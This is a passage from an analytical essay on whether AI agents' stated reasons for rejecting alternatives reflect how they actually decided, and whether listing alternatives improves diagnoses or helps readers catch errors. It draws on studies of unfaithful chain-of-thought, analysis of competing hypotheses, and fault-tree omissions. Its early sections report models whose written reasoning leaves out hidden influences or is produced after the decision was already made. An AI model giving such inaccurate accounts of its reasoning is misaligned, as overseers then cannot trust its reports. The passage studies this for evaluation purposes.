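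The debts in that example were real and probably mattered. With lower debts, the applicant might have got the loan whatever their religion. A planted influence can show that a list of reasons is incomplete, but not that the listed reasons had no effect. The models also disclosed many influences. In the hiring task, six of the seven models cited Spanish-language ability often enough that the researchers did not count it as hidden.

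Reversing a question can sometimes show that a model's stated reasons did not decide its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer had to be yes and the other no. The study sampled ten responses to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

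Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a striking example. Asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked the reverse, it answered no in 126 of 200, and one response argued that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents. The rates for several models were:

| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
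|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length did much better, though a larger reasoning budget made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't settled whether a model leaned toward an answer before or after it formed the argument for it. Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which might then change its answer.

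A researcher could test the shop's agent this way by adding "I suspect the new release" to the manager's request, or by reversing the order in which the request names the possible causes. If either change alters the diagnosis, and the agent's reasons for rejecting an outage don't mention the added sentence or the order, the list has left out something that affected the choice.

### Looking for the comparison in the trace

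An easier test uses the trace and needs no reruns. The reader finds the step where the agent settled on its choice and checks whether it had examined the rejected options by then. Suppose the shop's agent wrote "the release caused this" in its third step and opened the provider's status page in its ninth. The agent did make the check it cites, but only after it had reached a diagnosis, so the clean page can at most have confirmed that diagnosis.

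Opening the status page first doesn't prove that the agent used it. The agent may have ignored the page, or settled on the release long before it wrote so. Several methods are designed to detect such early decisions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off a model's reasoning partway through and asked for the answer at once. If the model already gives the answer it reaches with its full reasoning, it probably made the decision before writing the rest.

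Other researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from the numbers inside the network as the model writes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with a second model that read only the reasoning text. The paper measured how differently the two improved as the reasoning went on. A score near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. On the general-knowledge questions, which were easier, it had often settled on an answer well before its text showed one. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

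*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning often settles on an answer in a single step, and that later steps don't change the probability of that answer. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. If an agent considers an alternative explanation, such as an outage, only after that step, the comparison probably didn't affect its answer.

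An agent may even decide before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal state whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Altering that state to push the model towards the other decision changed its behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its reasoning.

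However, a probe can pick up a passing mention that looks like a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal state must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether or not the model will choose that candidate. An agent about to write "an outage is unlikely" might briefly look as if it had chosen the outage. Some models also decide late. In *Why2Speak*, a probe could predict the decision well only after the model had finished reasoning.

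*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that post-hoc reasoning, which is produced after the decision has been made, can still be faithful. An engineer who immediately rejects a switch because it would take too long, and writes that down an hour later, has still given the real reason.

The most direct way to test whether a step in the trace mattered is to change it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from there. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) ran a similar test on agents that had to avoid moving locked files. The researchers wrote pairs of tasks that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the agent working on the locked version the reasoning from the unlocked version. They did not see the agent move the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but with the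 swapped reasoning it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 41 of 104 for Qwen3.5-9B.

"The file is locked" is a reason for rejecting an action, so this is good evidence that such reasons can decide what an agent does. But the agents wrote this reasoning before they acted. A list an agent writes for the reader at the end of a task can't influence a choice the agent has already made, and it may leave out what the earlier reasoning contained.

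### Reasoning that the task requires

Many of these failures involve easy choices. A model can follow a remark like "I like the second answer" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the remark. On a hard problem, however, the model may need the written steps to reach the answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with 131 clues to the answers, some trivial and others that took work. In one, an email told the reader to solve a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and add 4 to the result. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

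In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments, because a model met it by writing out the steps from the clue to the answer, even if it gave a false source for them, such as a dream. When METR counted a run as faithful only if the model acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues.

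METR also had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first had used one. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on trivial clues, so reasoning that omits an influence can still contain signs of it. One weakness is that the models normally ignored many of the clues, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues, which may also have made them more likely to mention doing so.

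There is also evidence that explanations are informative on ordinary questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first would answer an altered question. Predictions were better with the explanation than without it. The model's own explanation also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models, which suggests that it contains information other models can't supply.

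The score in that study is the fraction by which an explanation reduces prediction errors. If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.25. When Luo and colleagues used the same score on questions where a hint had changed the answer, it was −0.083 for Qwen, which could be chance, and −0.190 for Gemma. Explanations may therefore be useful on average but still mislead readers when something hidden decided the answer.

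The shop's agent is most likely to reveal something informative in the steps it needs to reach an answer, such as comparing the time of the first failure with the time of the release, or adding up what each provider would charge over a year. It can reject an option in one line without doing this kind of work. METR tested models from 2025, and later ones may disclose less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

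### An experiment on lists of alternatives

Existing studies contain most of what is needed for an experiment that would settle whether agents' reasons for rejecting options are faithful. The experiment would need simulated tasks, such as the payment failure, in which researchers can edit anything the agent looks up. An agent would complete each task and list the options it rejected, with its reasons. A different model would then see the same evidence and the agent's decision, and write its own reasons for rejecting the same options.

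The outsider's list of defects is essential because removing an obvious defect from an option could change any sensible agent's mind, even if the agent hadn't considered it when first choosing. The comparison tests whether the agent's own reasons predict its behaviour better than plausible reasons from someone who didn't make the choice. It should use only defects that appear on just one of the two lists.

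| Edit to the rejected option | If the agent's reasons are faithful | If the agent's reasons are decoration |
|---|---|---|
| Add irrelevant text | The choice rarely changes | The choice rarely changes |
| Remove the defects that only the outsider named | The choice sometimes changes | The choice changes about equally often after either edit |
| Remove the defects that only the agent named | The choice changes much more often | (as above) |

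Where the lists overlap, the researchers would have to remove the shared defects from every version, since any one left in might keep the choice fixed and hide the effect of the others. In half the tasks, they could also plant a preference in the manager's request and check whether the list mentions it. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking for an explanation can itself change a decision, so some agents should learn about the list at the start, some only after choosing, and some never.

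Karvonen and colleagues sensibly count a shift of at least 50 percentage points as real and one of at most 15 as no effect, and they leave out anything in between. With 30 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two rates can reach 13 points, so smaller shifts could easily be chance.

The main obstacle is cost. With 100 tasks, two rejected options each, three edits per option and 30 runs per edit, the experiment needs 18,000 runs, plus runs of the unedited tasks. If each run used the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their research agents, the 18,000 runs would cost $54 million. Researchers would have to use short tasks or restart the agent just before its decision, with the edited evidence already provided. Restarting is much cheaper, but it can't show whether an early preference distorts the comparison by influencing which evidence the agent looks for.

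## Whether listing alternatives improves the answer

If the shop's agent has to add "provider outage" to its list, doing so might prompt it to check when the failures began. The requirement would then improve the diagnosis, even if the agent's stated reasons did not reflect how it reached its answer and nobody read the list.

An agent that has to list rival causes might think of one it would have missed, look for evidence it would have skipped, or weigh its existing evidence more fairly. The requirement could also do harm, because extra hypotheses take time to examine and may lead the agent away from a correct diagnosis. Most experiments with people test only how they weigh evidence, because the researchers supply both the hypotheses and the facts. Research on language models provides more evidence about whether the models can think of good hypotheses.

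### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ACH with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half had just completed training in ACH and followed its eight steps. The control group could use any approach and received the training afterwards. All the analysts judged which of four fictitious tribes a person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda.

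The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe:

| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The two groups performed as follows:

| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
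| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 1 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between the analysts' ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was and its actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. ACH made analysts much better at recognising useful evidence, but their probability estimates didn't improve. In the control group, analysts who rated the evidence better also tended to be more accurate, but the ACH group showed almost no such relationship. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working along the rows directs attention to each item of evidence and leaves analysts with only a crude sum for combining the items.

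Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to more than 1. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 1 reduced the average error for all 50 from 0.23 to 0.15 and made the two groups almost equally accurate. The trial is therefore better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm.

Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. But copying the population shares and ignoring all the evidence would have given an error of 0.095, and giving every tribe a probability of 25% would have given about 0.135, which is still lower than the typical analyst's error. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, although it did not improve the ranking of the tribes, as averaging the analysts' judgments did.

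The population shares are the base rates in this task. A 2019 paper by Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that the analysts using ACH were less likely than the control group to use base rates. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, that paper analysed the same experiment, so its finding may help explain the result but doesn't come from a second trial.

The most important detail for agents is that the control group also had to consider alternatives. The researchers gave both groups all four hypotheses, and asked the control group to consider how likely each one was and to "say why alternative hypotheses were rejected". The trial therefore shows that ACH was no better than simply asking for reasons for rejection, but it can't show whether asking for those reasons was better than not asking.

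### Other trials of ACH

In a 2008 trial by Lehner and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts. The trial divided only 24 participants among four conditions, so neither finding is reliable. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Whitesmith's 2019 study found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

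In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on a larger group, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. The participants judged whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. To make the evidence more realistic, the researchers described it with words such as "likely" and included informants of varying reliability. Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they associated with each term, so that the researchers could compare each person's conclusions with what that person's own figures implied.

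This design measures consistency, not accuracy. The ACH group was no more consistent than a group that used no particular technique. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to evidence and gave different answers to cases with the same underlying structure. People using ACH also tended to rate evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it supported both equally. ACH is supposed to expose such evidence, but it can do so only if the person filling in the matrix rates the evidence correctly.

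In another experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgments became less consistent, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin also found that people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. Pointing out the overlap made this mistake more common. An agent could make the same mistake by counting a customer complaint and the failed payment that caused it as independent evidence.

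The layout of the matrix may matter too. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) showed 161 people the same kind of information in different formats. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to show confirmation bias. Neither the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, nor a paragraph of text had this benefit. If participants read along the rows, the better layout led them to consider one hypothesis at a time, which is the habit Heuer wanted to prevent.

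In a second study, Dhami and colleagues found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so a remedy for it could do little for them. A developer should check whether an agent favours its first hypothesis before adding a procedure to correct this.

### What the artificial tasks leave out

Defenders of ACH object that these tasks are unlike real intelligence work, because analysts rarely have exact statistics or a complete set of hypotheses that exclude one another. The US government's guide also recommends ACH for large amounts of data, but 12 characteristics fit on one page. Mandel and colleagues agree that their task was unrealistic but see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should succeed on harder ones.

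That reply is convincing for the parts of ACH that the trials tested, which were rating the evidence and combining the ratings. It is weaker for the first two steps, thinking of hypotheses and working out what evidence to look for. A trial that supplies all the hypotheses and evidence can't show whether those steps help. In the payment example, the agent made its main mistake in those steps, when it left out the 14:02 log line.

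The results may not carry over to language models. A model with the whole incident report in its prompt may not need a matrix as much to keep track of the evidence, so it might gain even less from one. It might also follow the eight steps more consistently than an analyst who learned them that week.

### Considering the opposite

A much simpler instruction has worked better in psychology. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston had students who supported or opposed capital punishment read research for and against its effect on crime. Students tend to find fault with research that contradicts their views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased did not prevent this, but it helped to tell them to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

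This suggests that an instruction to an agent should name a specific check. "Consider the alternatives fairly" resembles the instruction that failed. "For each fact you dismissed, ask whether you would have dismissed it if it had supported your diagnosis" would be more promising. An agent that noticed the 14:02 failures but dismissed them as background noise would then have to ask whether it would have dismissed failures that began at 14:12, just after the release.

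Listing more alternatives can increase bias. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. They had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas and list either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who listed two, probably because ten were hard to think of and people took this difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible.

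It is unclear whether a language model would react to difficulty this way. But a developer who demands ten causes for every payment failure will probably get several far-fetched ones, and an agent that easily dismisses those might become too confident in its first idea. Following Heuer's advice that there is no correct number of hypotheses is safer than setting a fixed quota.

### Whether models can think of different explanations

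A list of alternatives can't improve the answer if every entry is a version of the same idea. An agent that lists only "the payment provider is down", "the provider's servers are overloaded" and "the provider is responding too slowly" has named three different faults but has not considered a problem at the shop.

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how many different explanations a model can find, using three kinds of puzzle for which they could work out every valid answer in advance. In the first, the model sees what happens when someone disturbs each part of a system, and proposes diagrams of which parts affect which others. In the second, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes what the whole stack could look like. In the third, it proposes logical rules that would explain how traits pass from parents to offspring.

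The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid answers. They then counted the share of proposals that were valid and the share of all valid answers that the model had found. If a puzzle has ten valid answers and a model gives the same correct one ten times, all its proposals are valid, but it has found only 10% of the answers. These were the results at the hardest level for two of the seven models:

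| Puzzle | GPT-5: valid proposals | GPT-5: valid answers found | GPT-4o: valid proposals | GPT-4o: valid answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 100% | 99% | 73% | 7% |
| Stacks of blocks | 100% | 99% | 19% | 14% |
| Logical rules | 65% | 48% | 68% | 14% |

On the logical rules, about two thirds of each model's proposals were valid, but GPT-4o repeated proposals far more often and found far fewer of the answers. A reader who checked only whether each hypothesis fitted the facts would have rated the two models about the same.

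Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to return to a few favourite hypotheses as the number of possibilities grows, but in their results this depends heavily on the model and the task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found at least 99% of the valid diagrams at the hardest level, while Claude Opus 4 found 51%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The puzzles also state all their rules, whereas nobody can list every possible cause of a payment failure.

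*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill. The researchers changed some of the facts of an everyday situation, and a model had to produce a new hypothesis that was plausible and consistent with the changed facts. An agent needs this skill to work out what the logs would look like if the release had been harmless. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both had notable limitations, but the test did not measure whether generating such hypotheses improves a later decision.

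### Models with a library of analytic techniques

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the requirement itself. Its benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases from six fields, including software failures, company finances and accident investigations. The researchers used AI agents to remove the conclusions from documents by experts, leaving the facts. Fifteen models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

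Each model did this in two ways. In one, it wrote its hypotheses in a single pass. In the other, it could choose several analytic techniques from a library of 12 and apply them in turn, using the results of each in the next. The library included ACH, devil's advocacy, and the premortem, in which the model assumes its leading hypothesis is wrong and looks for the mistake. Another model then compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders so that neither set gained from coming first. The researchers turned these judgments into ratings.

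The effect of the techniques varied widely between models. They raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 58. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change was close to zero. For comparison, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart without the techniques. A model's original rating barely predicted whether the techniques would help it.

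The average hides a difference between fields. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, the model could submit only one hypothesis. In finance, software operations and accident investigation, it could submit as many as it liked. Averaging the paper's ratings separately for these two groups gives the following changes:

| | Fields with one hypothesis | Fields with an open list |
|---|---|---|
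| Models that improved | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Average change | −25 | +25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 |

One possible explanation is that the techniques help a model find more hypotheses, which is useful only if the deliverable has room for them. But the fields differ in other ways too. The techniques come from intelligence analysis, so they may suit investigations better than scientific research.

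Some models also left out good hypotheses when they had room for them, which is the opposite of the padding that sceptics expect. Zhong and colleagues read several of the traces and found models that had identified a number of plausible explanations while working but submitted only a narrow selection. They call this candidate compression. The paper doesn't report how often it happened, so it may not explain much of the overall result.

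HypoArena is limited evidence about lists of alternatives because its ratings measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, not whether any of them is correct. The judge is told to favour a few well-supported hypotheses over many weak ones, so a long list that included the true cause could score lower than a short one that did not. Human experts ranked the models very similarly overall, but the paper gives a second AI judge's ratings only for hypotheses that the models wrote without the techniques, so the measured effect of the techniques comes from a single judge.

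The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of ACH, because models could combine it with other techniques or not use it. It doesn't separate the benefit of any technique from the benefit of spending longer on the problem, either. A model that works through several techniques before answering has more chances to notice a mistake than one that answers in a single pass.

### Rival diagnoses in medicine

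Doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses, a practice called differential diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on clinical cases in which they could request one further item of information at a time. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis but only 43.6% for differential reasoning, which was the weakest area for every model. A model can therefore often reach the right diagnosis without comparing it well with the alternatives.

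These figures show that models are relatively bad at the comparisons they are asked to make, but not that better comparisons would have produced better diagnoses. Some models also stopped gathering information too early. In one round they obtained only about a quarter of the available test results, and several asked for just one or two items before answering.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often the correct diagnosis was a model's first choice and how often it was anywhere in its first few. Accuracy rose most when counting the top three instead of only the first, so in some cases the model had listed the right diagnosis but preferred a wrong one. Such a list could help a doctor who reads it, even though writing it had not led the model to the right first choice.

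Missing information also lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in that study, put the correct diagnosis first in 35% of cases when it had to gather the information itself, and in 69% when it received everything. This suggests that a list of rival diagnoses would help more if the model wrote it early and used it to decide which tests to request. A list written after the last test can change only how the model interprets the results it already has.

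Neither medical study compared models that had to list rivals with models that did not, so neither measures the effect of the requirement.

### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would use cases with known causes, such as simulated payment systems in which researchers have planted a fault. The same agent would attempt every case under each of these conditions, starting afresh each time:

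| Condition | What the agent does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Investigates and gives a diagnosis | The starting point for every comparison |
| List afterwards | Gives a diagnosis, lists the rejected causes, and may then change its mind | Whether writing the list leads to corrections |
| List first | Lists possible causes before it looks for evidence | Whether an early list improves the search |
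| Extra checking | Gives a diagnosis, then spends as much time rechecking it as it would have spent on a list | Whether any extra work is just as good |
| Repeated answers | Makes several independent attempts for the same total cost and gives the most common diagnosis | Whether the money is better spent on more attempts |

Without the last two conditions, a benefit from extra effort on each case could be mistaken for a benefit from listing alternatives. A further condition could require a full ACH matrix, to test whether it helps more than a plain list.

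The trial should include many cases in which the obvious explanation is correct. If the obvious explanation were always wrong, an agent that always rejected its first idea would do well, and requiring alternatives would look more useful than it is. Researchers should also record which wrong diagnoses the list corrects and which correct ones it changes to wrong. If an agent is right in 60 of 100 cases without a list, and the list corrects 10 errors but introduces 5, the total rises to 65, but a developer might still want to know about the 5 new errors.

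Detecting a change of that size would take about 470 cases, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect. Using different cases in each condition would require roughly 1,500 per condition. Short simulated incidents would make either number feasible.

Besides the final diagnosis, the researchers should record whether the true cause appeared anywhere in the agent's work, whether it reached the final list, and whether the agent opened the evidence that settles the case. If that evidence is the payment log, a list could fail because the agent never thought of an outage, thought of one but didn't open the log, or read the log and misjudged it, and a developer would need a different remedy for each failure.

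Rejected options need a separate test, because a recommendation often has no single correct answer. In a simulation, researchers could carry out the agent's recommendation and the options it rejected, then compare how many payments each one saved and how much each one cost. They would have to set the shop's priorities in advance, since the option that saves the most payments may also be the most expensive.

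## Whether readers notice bad and missing alternatives

Even if writing the list doesn't change the agent's diagnosis, a reader may still catch the mistake. The agent might list a provider outage but dismiss it because the status page shows no problems, or it might never mention the provider. The second mistake is harder to catch, because the shop's engineer has to think of the provider without being prompted.

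### Fault trees with missing branches

People are bad at noticing missing causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. The tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions with three of the main branches missing. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

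If students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those failures to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those for professional mechanics who did the same task:

| Readers | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What readers estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
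| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the same branches missing, students moved 16% of the missing failures to "other", while mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, though they did a little better than that suggests. The size of their advantage is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

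The instructions had warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. An agent that ends its list with "other causes are possible" gives much the same warning, which may have as little effect. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. If an agent lists only a few ways a release could go wrong, a manager might therefore think the release is safer than it is.

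Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An agent could accidentally produce this effect if it listed "provider offline" and "provider overloaded" separately but gave the release a single entry.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three of the possible reasons why readers put too little in the last category. Readers may be unable to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree left out nothing important. The remedies differ. A reader who trusts the list too much needs to know how the agent compiled it, but that won't help a reader who can't think of another cause.

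These studies asked about failures in general and gave participants nothing to inspect. An engineer with access to the shop's logs may come across a missing cause without having to imagine it. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reviewing an agent's data analysis rarely proposed specific alternatives, even though they could see the analysis.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a more general form of this problem in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where he criticised inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Comparing hypotheses shows which of them is best, but that one may only be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, one also has to think that the truth is probably among the hypotheses compared, and the comparison gives no reason to think so.

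Peter Lipton replied to this objection in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) that anyone who accepts that scientists rank hypotheses reliably, as van Fraassen does for the sake of argument, must also accept that they can think of true ones. Scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, and the ranking would be unreliable if those theories were mostly false. They chose those theories from earlier lists of hypotheses, so those lists must often have included the truth.

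Lipton's reply gives some reason to trust lists in a familiar field. An engineer who knows how much evidence a clean status page provides has probably learned this from past outages, and so knows that outages happen. The reply gives less reason to trust a particular list, because an agent could correctly judge all the evidence about releases, outages and surges and still not think of an expired security certificate.

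Adding "something else" to the list makes it logically complete, but someone then has to estimate how probable the evidence would be under an unnamed cause. Take the earlier calculation in which the provider updates its status page quickly and none of the three causes explains the evidence well. Suppose the engineer gives "something else" a prior of 0.1 and reduces the other three in proportion. If the evidence has a probability of 0.05 under "something else", its posterior is about 13%. If that probability is 0.3, the posterior is about 47%. The engineer has no good way to choose between 0.05 and 0.3, so the entry is mainly useful as a reminder to keep looking.

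### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A wrongly dismissed alternative should be easier to catch than a missing one, since the reader can see both the alternative and the agent's reason for rejecting it. One difficulty is that the agent has already said which answer it prefers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision aids should usually stop making recommendations. Under his approach, called evaluative AI, they give evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering and leave the decision to the person.

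Miller contrasts his proposal with the usual kind of contrastive explanation, which gives reasons for the machine's answer and against all the others. He regards this as a way of persuading people to accept the answer. An agent's list of rejected alternatives normally takes this form. The first payment report, for example, gives only evidence for the release and against the outage. Under Miller's proposal, the agent would also have to report any evidence for the outage and against the release.

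Miller bases his case on two psychological claims, that people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it and that experts normally reach decisions by forming a few hypotheses and looking for evidence about each. He intends the approach for infrequent, fairly important decisions where somebody is accountable and has time to explore.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, a program calculated the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a hypothesis and all its rivals taken together. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Using the engineer's earlier probabilities and natural logarithms, the early failures in the payment example have a weight of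 about −2.4 for the release, +1.7 for an outage and +0.8 for a surge.

One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction. The last group saw the evidence about all three price bands, also without the prediction.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | The same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
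| Error score for the stated probabilities (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every band did better overall and took no longer. However, the program was wrong about half of the twelve houses, and few people would keep using such an unreliable aid. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on every band reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 7. If those rates held for a better program, the two effects would cancel out when it was right about 76% of the time. Above that, showing the prediction would lead to fewer errors. This estimate still favours Miller's approach, because it assumes that everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose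 the right band.

Participants found misleading evidence harder to resist. One house belonged in the high band, but all the evidence about the medium band was positive and there was strong evidence against the high band. Every participant chose medium. Evidence on every hypothesis helps little if the agent misreports it or leaves out the payment log.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a later experiment, is less favourable to the proposal but more informative about lists. It asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. The simulated AI advice was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no help. The groups did differ in their criterion, which is how much evidence people needed before they said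 a theme was there.

Accuracy can stay almost the same despite such a change. Suppose one person spots 50% of real themes and wrongly reports 16% of absent ones, while another spots 69% and wrongly reports 31%. If half the themes are real, the first person is right 67% of the time and the second 69%. Both tell real themes from absent ones about equally well, but the second makes almost twice as many false reports. The first person's criterion is 0.5, and the second's is 0, which is neutral.

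| Help received | Change in the criterion compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09, not statistically significant |

The third row is the closest to an agent's list of alternatives. Letting people explore other interpretations did not cancel the effect of the recommendation, and the explanation seems to have increased it. Whether this did any harm is less clear, because people without help had a criterion of about 1.16. They were already very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Exploring without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

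### Explanations for both answers

A developer who still wants a recommendation could have the agent also argue for the rejected answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested this on fact-checking with 80 online workers.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read a model's explanation of why a claim was true or false worked faster than people using a search engine, with similar accuracy. But they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people arguments both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but had no significant advantage over the search engine. For the shop's engineer, opening the payment log may work just as well as reading two good arguments about it.

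Which alternative the AI explains also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make such decisions on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not reduce the accuracy of their decisions.

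An agent that expects the engineer to suspect a traffic surge should therefore explain why it rejected that explanation, even if other alternatives are more likely. But Buçinca and colleagues measured what people learned, which doesn't show whether a better-informed engineer would spot a bad reason for rejecting an alternative.

### One advocate or two

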